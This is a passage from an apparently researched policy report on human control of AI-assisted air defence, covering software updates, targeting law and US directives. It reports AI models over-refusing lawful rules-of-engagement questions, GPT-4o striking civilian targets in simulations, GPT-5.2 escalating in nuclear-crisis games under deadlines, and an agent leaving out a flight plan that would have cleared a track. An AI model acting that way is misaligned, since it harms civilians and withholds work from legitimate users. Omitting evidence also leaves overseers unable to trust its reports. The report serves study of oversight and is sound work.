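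A model may also know the rules without following them. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o shared first place with 95.4%, yet in Drinkall's simulations it struck civilian targets about a third of the time. Some models refused questions about weapons control status, apparently because of words such as "engage", so a crew asking whether "weapons tight" permits a shot might get no answer.

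Newer models still make legal errors. In Li and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92% of the points where a constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85%. Step-by-step reasoning raised these figures by 2.5 to 4.1 percentage points. The tests differ too much from Drinkall's for a comparison to show whether models have improved, and they do not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

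Deadlines can also change how a model behaves. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won 75% of its games with a deadline, where it was far more willing to escalate. Each model played only 12 games against its rivals, and the deadlines were a fixed number of turns in a political crisis, so the results are not a basis for predicting how air defence software would behave. They are a reason to test that software under realistic time limits.

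### Who makes the judgement?

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that human judgement can lose its force even when a person approves every shot. (The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.) Her argument concerns AI agents that combine battlefield data, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Such an agent takes the initiative. It decides which sources to consult, when it has enough evidence and when to ask a person.
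2. It also interprets what orders and conflicting reports mean. It breaks a commander's goal into smaller ones, and its memory of earlier events can change how it reads new ones.
3. These choices largely explain why one target was hit and another was not.
4. Human judgement counts only if it is a meaningful part of that explanation.
5. A person who approves a shot on evidence that the agent has selected therefore does not supply the judgement that policies call for.

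Davidovic compares the operator to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone like the suspect was near the crime and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but an innocent person faces trial because of what the officer chose to pass on. RL31's flight plan corresponds to the video, because it shows that track 207 is not a threat.

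She considers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. She replies that an agent which keeps revising its goals and memory takes the outcome too far from anything they intended. The second is that people could supervise the agent. She replies that the volume of data would force them to rely on another AI system. The third is that a person still makes the final decision, which she answers with the example of the prosecutor.

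The claim about initiative depends on how the system is designed. If an ordinary program displays every flight plan near an unknown track, the language model cannot leave one out. Davidovic warns that a language model may end up interpreting even explicit rules about when to consult a person, and she recommends that engineers keep some rules outside the model's control. Davidovic's point about supervision depends on scale. An operator can open the seven sources on track 207 herself, but nobody could open every source for an agent that scans thousands of reports.

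The argument is weaker when it moves from the claim that the agent selects the evidence to the claim that the operator's decision involves no judgement. Suppose the police officer hands over the alibi and the prosecutor drops the case. The officer still chose what went into the file, but the prosecutor's judgement explains the result. Similarly, an operator who reads a full summary, telephones the airfield and holds fire has exercised judgement. Her approval becomes meaningless when the agent leaves out something that would have changed her mind and she cannot tell that it is missing. The medical evidence suggests that this could happen often, but the rate has to be measured. The argument therefore gives a good reason to distrust approval as a safeguard, but it doesn't show that approval is always worthless.

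Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have put such systems into practice. She thinks a ban would be unrealistic, and her main advice is to stop treating a person's final approval as the primary safeguard.

A defender of these systems can reply that crews have depended on filtered displays for decades. Radar software discards most returns before anyone sees them, the large screen on the Vincennes left out live altitude, and software chose the missile symbol that the Patriot crew saw in 2003. A good summary may also give the operator more time to exercise judgement. If finding and reading each of the seven sources takes 30 seconds, she needs three and a half minutes. A summary that takes 6 seconds to write and 40 to read saves her about 2 minutes 45 seconds, which is long enough to telephone the airfield.

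This reply is convincing for a summary with fixed sources, provided that the operator spends the time it saves on checking and her commander doesn't give her more tracks instead. It is less convincing for an agent that chooses its own sources. The Vincennes's screen left out the same information every day, so a crew could learn to look elsewhere for the altitude, and the Navy knew what to fix after the accident. An agent might find the flight plan on Monday and miss it on Tuesday, so the operator couldn't form a reliable habit of checking for what it misses.

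## How do software upgrades change human control over time?

A crew can learn its system's weaknesses only while the software stays the same. An update may remove a weakness, introduce another, or automate a task the crew used to perform, without changing how the radar and launcher look. Upgradeable autonomy is a weapon's capacity to take over more functions through new software, without new hardware.

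A series of updates, each made for a good reason, could leave the operator with little control even though nobody decided to remove it. Updates can also increase control by giving the operator better evidence or more time. There are hardly any public measurements of either effect, so the argument rests mostly on the history of existing weapons and on the incentives created by the rules for approving software.

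### What an update can change

In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Burak Oktenli writes that every autonomous weapon has an "engineering permission state". This is the set of actions that its software may take at a given moment without fresh human approval. For a simple battery, it might be:

P = {detect, track, label, recommend}

When the operator approves a shot at one track, the approval covers only that shot. Suppose a software update allows the battery to fire at small drones within 3 km without her approval. She could previously prevent such a shot by doing nothing, but now she has to intervene.

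Software may also contain functions that nobody has switched on. An update can add such a function without affecting anyone, and a change of settings a year later can switch it on.

| Change | Before | After | Effect on the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling a dormant function | Software recommends shots | It can also fire in automatic mode | Her approval becomes optional |
| Turning approval into a timed veto | No shot until she approves | A shot after 10 seconds unless she objects | Her silence now means "fire" |
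| Widening target types or areas | Automatic fire at small drones within 3 km | Automatic fire at all drones within 6 km | Four times the area, and more kinds of aircraft to confuse |
| Grouping approvals | One approval, one shot | One approval, up to 12 shots | One decision covers tracks she may not have checked |
| Assigning her more weapons | One battery | Three batteries, each with the same permissions | Less time for each track |
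| Replacing the model behind a recommendation | Old model, same permissions | New model, same permissions | Unfamiliar mistakes |

Grouped approvals are hard to judge because the operator still approves everything. If each track in a group of 12 independently has a 1% chance of being harmless, the group has an 11% chance of containing at least one harmless track (1 − 0.99¹²). Under US policy, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if it engages only "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* criticises the policy for not specifying how tightly bound such a group must be. Its example is drones sent to attack a formation of tanks that has scattered by the time the drones arrive. An air defence crew would face the same difficulty if 12 drones split up after the operator had approved the group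 and one crossed the path of a friendly helicopter. The software would have to determine which tracks the approval still covered.

Giving one operator more batteries or installing a new model leaves each battery's permission state unchanged, so a reviewer who compared only permission states would miss either change. If a battery may fire at tracks that the software labels "small drone", a new model changes which objects get that label, and so which objects the battery may fire at under the same permission. A new model also makes some of the crew's knowledge out of date. Operators who have learned that the old model mistakes large birds for drones at dusk may keep checking for birds while the new model mislabels light aircraft in rain.

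People mislabel objects too. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* reports that in February 2026, US border personnel used a borrowed military laser against metallic party balloons they had mistaken for drug cartels' drones. No software update caused this mistake, but it illustrates how permission to fire at drones in practice covers anything a person or program identifies as a drone.

Permissions can also widen without new software, and a history of software versions would not include such a change. According to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, one memorandum replaced about ten older ones in December 2025 and gave commanders at US bases more discretion to act against drones.

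### The Altius: more capability than permission

Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 are drones that can carry out attacks. When Anduril's Lattice software connects them, they can recognise and track targets and coordinate as a swarm under one operator. Just Security reports that Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop". In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that once the drone has identified a possible target, the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort, which would put a person in the loop. Just Security concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon, but that its design and standard operating procedure make it semi-autonomous.

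The gap between C and P is therefore wide, and closing it might take little more than a new setting and a new procedure. Just Security attributes such restraint partly to technical limits, including vulnerability to hacking and unexpected interactions with the surroundings. If engineers overcome those limits, one reason for requiring approval will disappear, while the pressure to respond faster will remain.

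The Altius creates an opportunity for human control to erode, but there is no public report that anyone has removed the operator's approval. The account of how operators use it comes from one interview with the head of the company that sells it. The case shows that a company and its customers can leave a capability unused for years. However, the Altius is an attack weapon, not an air defence weapon, so its users face less pressure from incoming missiles than a battery's crew does.

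### Five small updates

In a hypothetical example, a battery protects an air base from small drones. Rule-based software labels each track and lists the reasons for the label, and one operator approves every shot. During a raid, a new track appears about once a minute, so she has about 60 seconds for each.

The battery receives five software updates over four years. Suppose the operator at first catches 80 of every 100 wrong recommendations, and each update reduces the number she catches by 10%. After the fifth update, she catches about 47 of every 100.

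| Update | Who decides to fire | Time to decide | Errors caught per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Operator, for each shot | 60 s a track | 80 |
| 1. A trained model replaces the rules and gives no reasons | Operator, for each shot | 60 s a track | 72 |
| 2. She takes on two more batteries | Operator, for each shot | 20 s a track | 65 |
| 3. One approval covers up to four tracks flying together | Operator, for each group | 80 s for a group of four | 58 |
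| 4. The software fires unless she objects | The commander who authorised this mode, subject to her veto | 10 s a group | 52 |
| 5. The mode covers all drones, out to 6 km instead of 3 km | The same | 10 s a group, with four times the area to watch | 47 |

Each update has a sensible reason. The trained model is more accurate than the rules, the base is short of operators, and drones have started to arrive in groups. Some drones then get through while the operator is still deciding, and later the enemy switches to larger ones. Together, the updates replace a person who approves each shot after a minute's thought with one who has ten seconds to stop four shots, although no one ever proposes that change.

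If each update reduces the number of errors the operator catches by 10%, after five updates she catches about 59% (0.9⁵) as many as she did at the start. The number she misses rises from 20 in every 100 to 53. The increase is larger for a more skilled operator. One who missed only 5 in every 100 at first would miss 44, almost nine times as many.

Ordinary testing could overlook this. Suppose testers plant 50 wrong recommendations in the test of each version, and the operator catches 40 with the original software and 36 after the first update. Two equally good operators would differ by at least that much about two times in five, so the testers would reasonably conclude that nothing had changed. They could reach the same conclusion after every update. If they compared the last version with the first, they would find that the operator caught about 24 instead of 40, a drop that chance would almost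 never produce.

The 90% figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for a real weapon. Five real updates would not all have the same effect, and the change to a timed veto would probably reduce the number of errors the operator catches more than the others would. If each update left her catching 97% as many errors, she would still catch 86% as many after five. A single update that raised the number she caught by a quarter would offset two that each cut it by a tenth. The example therefore depends on updates continuing to reduce the number she catches, which would have to be checked on real weapons.

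### Has this happened in real air defences?

Bode and Watts attribute the small but complex roles of air defence operators to a long series of software updates. Their catalogue of 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated, is the fullest attempt to answer this question. It records each system's upgrades and variants and, where possible, how fast the system responds in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once.

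Some upgrades fit this account well. New algorithms reportedly helped a modernised Goalkeeper, a Dutch close-in gun, detect targets sooner and switch between them faster. Aegis gained ballistic missile defence in 2005, which Bode and Watts think probably required more automation. Russia's AK-630M-2, an upgraded ship's gun, can also attack people and firing positions on shore, according to its exporter. This goes well beyond shooting at missiles, the use for which many people accept this type of weapon.

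Bode and Watts also argue that automating air defence has changed how much human control people regard as acceptable. Armed forces automated these systems to cope with faster threats, and operators moved from controlling engagements to supervising them. After accidents, the forces changed some practices but did not reconsider whether so much automation was appropriate. The operators' smaller role came to seem normal without any public debate. When governments began to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations, they concentrated on future technology and treated existing air defences as unproblematic. Any standard they agree on may therefore start from a level of control that practice has already lowered.

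Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that Iron Dome and Phalanx seemed to function within the bounds of meaningful human control, reasoning that they fire at munitions in fairly controlled surroundings and that a person can override them. A British parliamentary answer in 2014 stated that people acquired all targets in British operations, except in a few cases such as Phalanx.

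This is good evidence that people judge air defence by a different standard, but weaker evidence that the standard fell. Showing a fall would require evidence that people once applied a stricter standard to the same task. Second World War gunners aimed by hand, but largely because no machine could do it for them. The exception may also reflect a considered judgement that automatic fire at an incoming missile is justified, and not merely habit.

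The catalogue is similarly limited as evidence about upgrades. Phalanx entered service in 1980 as an automatic weapon, so the largest reduction in the operator's role came with the weapon itself, not a later update. Several close-in systems, including Crotale, Goalkeeper and Pantsir-S1, have a reported response time of about six seconds, but this figure measures the machine's speed in automatic mode, not how long an operator had to decide before or after an upgrade.

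Bode and Watts acknowledge the limits of their sources and describe their entries as indicative, not definite. Manufacturers may exaggerate what their products can do, failed tests rarely become public, and the rules of engagement are secret and often change. A system may also have automatic functions that its crews never use, so brochures are a much better source for C than for P. The catalogue makes it credible that automation has accumulated in steps, but it doesn't record how many errors operators caught before and after upgrades.

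### Faster approval in 2026

Militaries are under pressure to update air defences quickly. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the US military counted 230 drone incursions over its American installations in the year to September 2024 and about 420 in the following year. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that in July 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, allowed troops to modify small drones in the field. Two drones of the same type may therefore no longer behave alike.

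Hegseth turned to counter-drone defences in a directive dated 28 September 2026, which the Pentagon released on 2 October. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, describes its main provisions:

- Officials who review requests for counter-drone equipment must treat delay as an operational risk.
- Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the military's counter-drone work, will hold shared data on hazards and approved safety measures for use in weapon safety reviews.
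- A single process will cut the time to obtain an authority to operate, the security approval for running a system on military networks, from months to weeks or days. This applies to systems that have passed testing and validation.

A corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to provide legal help and assist with reviews before fielding (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Legal reviews continue, but completed ones now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. Under the memo, officials must also record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force.

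Counting delay as a risk is reasonable. Suppose an update would cut the share of drones that a defence misses from 10% to 5%. At 420 incursions a year, a six-month delay would let about ten more through, though probably few of the 420 were attacks. But an official who delays an update now creates an immediate record, whereas harm from a hasty approval may appear years later and be hard to trace to one decision. Unless the task force also records approvals that turn out badly, officials will have a reason to approve doubtful updates. As Vincent describes them, neither version of the directive removes an operator's approval of a shot.

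The other change applies to military software in general. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, describes software as "never done". It directs developers to treat testing and compliance checks as "continuous activities, not final gates", and officials to delegate decisions to the lowest practical level. An approval process built on these principles suits a long series of small updates, whose combined effect is easier to miss than that of larger ones.

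The instruction also contains safeguards. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) emphasises that developers remain fully accountable for code that AI has written. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Each organisation within the department must set performance benchmarks for its AI, verify them before deployment and monitor them during use. It must also keep records of the models, versions and important datasets used to generate or test software. "Not final gates" therefore does not mean that developers can deploy software without testing it.

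Much depends on the benchmarks each organisation chooses. In the example of the five updates, the classifier's accuracy score could improve every time while the operator caught fewer of its remaining errors. The Department of War also wants developers to measure users' satisfaction. Operators may well prefer software that interrupts them less, but an interruption is sometimes their only chance to notice a mistake.

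### When upgrades strengthen control

Defenders of upgrades can point out that inadequate software caused several accidents. For example, an update that narrowed Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles could have saved the Tornado's crew in 2003 without changing the operator's role. Keeping old software also carries risks, because enemies change their drones, and a classifier that worked well three years ago may no longer recognise them.

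Upgrades can also improve what the operator sees. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the US Navy began a seven-year research project that, according to Bode and Watts, led to changes in the Aegis displays meant to remove obvious sources of error. They also cite an upgrade that added an infrared camera to the Crotale missile system. The manufacturer says an operator can use the camera to tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, or a Finnish aircraft from a Russian one, while radar shows only that something is there. The camera is new hardware, but a software update that displayed an existing camera's picture beside the track could have a similar effect.

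Faster software can give the crew more time for judgement. In the earlier example of a missile flying at 900 m/s, the system took 10 seconds to form and classify the track, which left the crew 7 seconds. If an update cut those 10 seconds to 4, the crew would have 13 seconds, unless the commander used the extra time to fire earlier.

An update can also make the system record what the software recommended, what the operator saw and, if she refused the recommendation, why. These records would include correct refusals, which accident inquiries miss.

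Software can narrow a weapon's permissions as well as widen them. Oktenli proposes that a weapon should lose a permission as soon as the evidence behind it deteriorates, and regain it only after the evidence has stayed good for some time or an operator approves it again. Suppose an enemy jams a battery's sensors for 2 seconds in every 10. If permission to fire returned as soon as the signal did, it would switch off and on six times a minute, and the enemy could partly control when the battery was allowed to shoot. If the software required 30 seconds of clean data, the permission would not return until the jamming stopped.

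An enemy could exploit that caution by jamming continuously. Oktenli replies that the weapon could keep tracking targets and passing on data, and could keep permission to fire at some types of target if several independent sensors agreed. He would also cancel an operator's approval if the track, the model version or the policy changed before the shot, so approval under one version of the software would not carry over to the next.

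The hardest argument for critics of automation to answer is that people may matter less because the machine has improved. The operator described earlier ends up catching 47 of every 100 software errors instead of 80. If each update also cuts the number of errors by a fifth, five updates reduce 100 errors to 33. She misses about 17 of these, compared with 20 at the start, so the base is slightly safer even though she contributes much less. The number of wrong shots would stay level if each update cut the software's errors by about 18%.

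Bode and Watts would not welcome that result, even though it reduces the number of wrong shots, because they want a person to be able to scrutinise each decision. There is also a practical risk, because the software's improvement may hold only in the conditions in which engineers tested it. If an enemy finds a way to deceive the new model, the operator who would once have caught 80 of every 100 errors will now catch 47.

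### Telling erosion from improvement

Data from successive versions of the same weapon could settle much of this. The table uses the same hypothetical battery and keeps the number of tracks fixed. The machine originally made 100 errors on those tracks.

| Outcome after five updates | Machine errors | Share caught | Wrong shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Control erodes and the software is no better | 100 | 47% | 53 |
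| Control erodes but the software improves | 33 | 47% | 17 |
| The software improves and control does not erode | 33 | 80% | 7 |

If armed forces counted only wrong shots, the third outcome would look like a modest success and they would miss the loss of human checking. They could not tell the third outcome from the fourth by measuring only the software's accuracy. They would need both measures, as well as the number of threats that got through, because an operator can catch every error by refusing every shot.

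The share of errors caught can mislead too. Suppose 50 of the original 100 errors are obvious and 50 are subtle, and the operator catches all of the obvious ones and 30 of the subtle ones. If an update then removes the obvious errors, her share falls from 80% to 60%, although her skill has not changed and the number of wrong shots is still 20. To avoid this, testers would have to plant the same set of errors in exercises with every version, varying the details so that crews did not memorise them. They would need about 440 planted errors for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share caught from 80% to 72%.

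For each version, the record would also have to include the permission state in force, the number of weapons and tracks per operator, the time operators had for each decision, and the time they used. It should include policy changes as well as software changes. If the armed forces updated randomly chosen batteries a few months before the rest, researchers could separate the effect of the update from the effects of changes in the threat or the crews. Withholding a useful update for an experiment may be wrong in wartime, but large forces rarely update every battery on the same day anyway.

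Very little information about how software upgrades change human control is public, and one possible source has changed its focus. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026) began in April as a study of how far the services had followed the task force's policy on testing, acquiring and using counter-drone systems. In June the inspectors changed its objective and retitled it *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS)* (2026). Inspectors can find out whether these systems work together without learning whether their operators catch more or fewer errors than they did a year ago.

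## What do law and government policy require?

Neither the law of war nor American policy requires a person to approve every shot an air defence battery fires. The law limits what people may attack and requires them to check a target before attacking it, while national policies determine which officials must approve a weapon before anyone uses it. Governments have argued in Geneva for more than a decade about adding rules for autonomous weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to keep drafting for two more years, without deciding whether the rules will be legally binding.

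### One shot under the law of war

Track 207, the unidentified object approaching a port, could be a relief flight or an attack drone, and the crew has about eight minutes. The rule of distinction allows the crew to fire only at military objectives, which would include an attack drone but not a relief flight. Because the crew doesn't know which one Track 207 is, the rule of precautions, which requires them to do everything feasible to verify a target, matters a good deal.

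A call to the relief flight's airfield takes perhaps a minute and could settle the question. An operator who has eight minutes and fires without calling has probably broken the rule, even if the object turns out to be a drone. With seven seconds, nobody could make the call, and the same shot could be lawful. The duty therefore gets lighter as time runs out. That is fair to a crew under surprise attack, though an armed force could also benefit from building a battery that never leaves time to check. But the duty covers planners too, so a direct line to the airfield counts as feasible if a commander could have set one up the day before.

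(For fighting in the air or at sea, Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions", which some commentators consider slightly less demanding. With eight minutes and a telephone, the difference hardly matters.)

Even if the call confirms that the track is a drone, the crew must consider where the wreckage will fall. The rule of proportionality may require the crew to hold fire or wait until the drone is over water. Lawyers disagree about whether this rule protects a state's own civilians, who are usually the ones below. The crew must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. In automatic mode, this duty has little practical effect unless somebody is watching and can stop the shot.

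It is harder to say who verifies a target that a weapon has chosen for itself. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) points out that selecting targets without human intervention is central to the definition of an autonomous weapon. On a strict reading, a person must verify each target, which would rule out automatic mode. On a looser reading, a commander can verify targets in advance by setting conditions so narrow that anything meeting them is almost certainly a military objective. The looser reading is reasonable for a ship's gun that fires only at fast objects diving at the ship, because almost nothing civilian does that. It is much less reasonable for a battery that may fire at anything its software labels "small drone", because hobbyists and police fly them too.

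The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) in Geneva, leans towards the looser reading. It calls for a person to assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. A person can assess those effects before switching the weapon on.

Full compliance with these rules would not have prevented several of the accidents described earlier. The law of distinction protects civilians, not a state's own combatants, so friendly pilots depend on their own side's procedures for protection. The crews who shot down the Tornado, the F/A-18 and the Super Hornet therefore did not break that law.

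### Reviewing new and altered weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own reviews, no outside body checks them, and governments rarely publish the results.

The Protocol does not specify how much a weapon's software must change before the weapon counts as "new" and needs a review. A battery that receives its fourth update in two years still has the same launcher and missiles. The 2025 draft recommends reviewing any modification with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its expected effects. Replacing the model that labels tracks could easily qualify. Giving one operator three batteries instead of one could reduce her control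 more than replacing the model would, but it probably would not qualify because the weapon stays the same.

The draft recommends these reviews in addition to states' existing legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, wanted that qualification removed so that the whole passage could become law. It pointed out that Article 36 already makes weapons reviews compulsory, but that article binds only states that have joined the Protocol. The United States, Israel, Iran and Türkiye have not, though most lawyers consider the basic targeting rules binding on them as customary law. American policy nevertheless requires a legal review when the armed forces modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, which makes it more explicit than the treaty on software updates.

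### Who answers for a wrongful shot?

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible, because international law attributes its armed forces' actions to it even if nobody intended the harm. A state may pay compensation without accepting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655.

It is hard to convict an individual of a war crime because conviction generally requires intent or knowledge, or under some rules recklessness. An operator who honestly mistakes an airliner for a fighter has not deliberately attacked civilians, but may still face discipline or prosecution under national law. In 2023, an Iranian court convicted ten members of the armed forces over the downing of Flight 752.

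Commanders are responsible for unlawful orders they give, and for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. This second kind of responsibility does not cover mistakes by software, because software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. Suing the manufacturer may not work either. Families of passengers on Iran Air 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis, but an American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because US law bars such claims over wartime combat.

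People who see an accountability gap argue that a conviction requires someone to have had a guilty state of mind about the attack. If a weapon selects a target that nobody foresaw, they say, no one had that state of mind, so there is no crime for which a commander could answer. According to ThePrint, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the Geneva group, reported in March 2026 that some states want new rules to close such gaps.

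One reply is that existing law covers anyone who switches on a weapon knowing that it cannot tell airliners from bombers, because that person is at least reckless. Another is that human decisions leave the same gap. A person fired at Iran Air 655, and the American inquiry found no culpable conduct. Both replies are sound, but neither covers a shot that results from several reasonable decisions. In the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, developers had written software that misclassified some aircraft, a superior ordered the launchers to ready, and the battery fired by itself. When a person fires by mistake, investigators can at least ask why that person believed the target was hostile, but in this case perhaps nobody formed an independent belief about the target.

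The 2025 draft addresses this by affirming that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines, and requiring a responsible human chain of command and effective procedures for investigating incidents. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomes that affirmation but maintains that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. That is true of blame for a particular shot, but a state can pay compensation whether or not anyone controlled the weapon, and it can punish an officer for putting an unsuitable weapon into service.

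### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known by its number, Directive 3000.09. Its categories depend on who selects the target:

| Category | Definition, in brief | Air defence example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | A battery that waits for approval of each track |
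| Autonomous | Once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | A battery in automatic mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | An autonomous weapon whose operator can intervene and end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs | The same battery with an operator who has time to stop it |

The directive classes supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* instead contrasts the two and equates autonomous weapons with "human out of the loop". That distinction is easier to remember, but it could lead readers to think that a supervised Patriot in automatic mode is not autonomous under the directive.

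A "specific target group" means something like a particular flight of enemy aircraft, not a general type of target. An operator who approves an attack on a formation of 12 drones has therefore selected her targets. If a commander instead authorises fire in advance at "small drones within 3 km", the commander has not selected specific targets, which makes the weapon autonomous.

The design of all these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that this flexibility was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. Other provisions partly clarify the phrase. A weapon must complete engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must stop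 or request more input. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, which must give them transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A ship does not meet the feedback requirement if its crew does not know that its IFF has failed.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development, and a similar group of three must approve it before the armed forces field it. Among other things, they must verify that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need.

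Air defences are often exempt from the senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel (equipment rather than people) for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations with personnel, or on crewed ships and vehicles. The 2023 text extends the exemption to networked defences located away from the installation, and to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. An exempt weapon must still meet the human judgment standard and undergo testing and a legal review, and officials are supposed to document why it qualifies.

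One of these conditions is that the operator must be able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. If a missile takes five seconds to reach its target and the operator needs ten to recognise an airliner, the weapon is probably not operator-supervised in the directive's sense, however closely she watches. Another condition is that the defence must be local. A gun that protects one ship clearly qualifies, but a shield for a whole country, such as Golden Dome, is hard to describe as local. It is also unclear whether crewed aircraft are excluded, because they are equipment and so may count as "materiel".

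### Updates and learning under the directive

An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that the weapon falls outside its earlier approval. This test can't be applied to an exempt weapon, because it has no earlier approval.

The hypothetical battery that received five updates is semi-autonomous through the first three, so they need no senior review. The fourth makes it autonomous by letting it fire unless the operator objects. But it protects an air base from drones, so it would probably qualify for the exemption as long as the operator can still intervene in time. The fifth only adds targets and range. The operator's role could therefore shrink with every update without senior officials reviewing any of them.

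Each update would still need testing. After a weapon's initial operational tests, testers must confirm that further changes have not degraded "critical safety features", and the director of operational testing can order extra tests of each new operating state. These rules should cover the new automatic mode. They would cover a drop in the number of errors an operator notices only if testers regard the operator as a safety feature, which the directive does not clearly require.

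The directive has no separate rule for weapons that keep learning in service. It relies on testing, monitoring for changes in data and surroundings, and the ability to reprogram a weapon quickly when it does not behave as intended. The Geneva draft of 2025 more directly recommends that a system not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

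### NSPM-11 and the missing update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Three months after that deadline, there is no public sign of the update. The 2023 text remains the latest public version, though the Pentagon could have issued a revision without publishing it.

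The memorandum gives only a general idea of what the update should contain. The update is meant to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop could satisfy that definition, but so could someone who reviewed the shots the next morning and changed the settings. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm that advises government contractors, warned that the update could radically change the American approach, but this is speculation so far because nobody outside the government has seen the update.

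*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new headquarters for its scattered drone programmes to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Pentagon officials may therefore be setting it up under a policy that the president has already ordered them to replace.

### Is targeting software a weapon?

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems. It covers software inside a battery that cues or prioritises targets, but probably not a separate language model that summarises track 207 for the operator, even though a summary that omits the relief aircraft's flight plan could lead her to shoot the aircraft down.

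One proposed remedy is to expand the definition to include such software. Just Security argues that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected systems than in any single weapon, and that the updated directive should reflect AI that plans and advises before anyone fires. S. 4697, a 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress, uses a broader definition of an autonomous weapon, as a weapon system that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further intervention. Because of the word "or", the definition, read literally, would cover a battery that identifies targets by itself but waits for a person to fire. It is still limited to weapon systems, so it might not cover a separate summariser.

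The case for a wider definition of a weapon is that a wrong label can kill people just as easily when it comes from a separate computer. The case against is that radars, maps and chat programs also influence who gets shot at, and reviewing all of them as weapons would make it harder to scrutinise the dangerous ones. A workable boundary might depend on function, so that software would need review, wherever it runs, if it labels tracks, ranks them or selects the evidence for a firing decision, but not if it only displays a fixed set of data.

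### The Senate's provisions and the British standard

Congress may write parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes provisions in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, which the committee completed on 10 June. The provisions keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but spell out more of what it requires: operator supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. They would also make the existing review process a legal requirement.

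The bill's most useful provision for air defence may be a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If it included wrong recommendations that operators rejected, it would supply evidence that accident inquiries lack. Enforcement is weaker, because the bill would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work as intended, and the administration had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two thirds.

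Committee approval is the last confirmed step for these provisions. To become law, they would have to pass both chambers, survive negotiations between them, and receive the president's signature. The same draft recommends a command for robotics and autonomous systems. The Pentagon memo Vincent describes, dated 30 November, allows that Congress may not pass the legislation the new headquarters needs.

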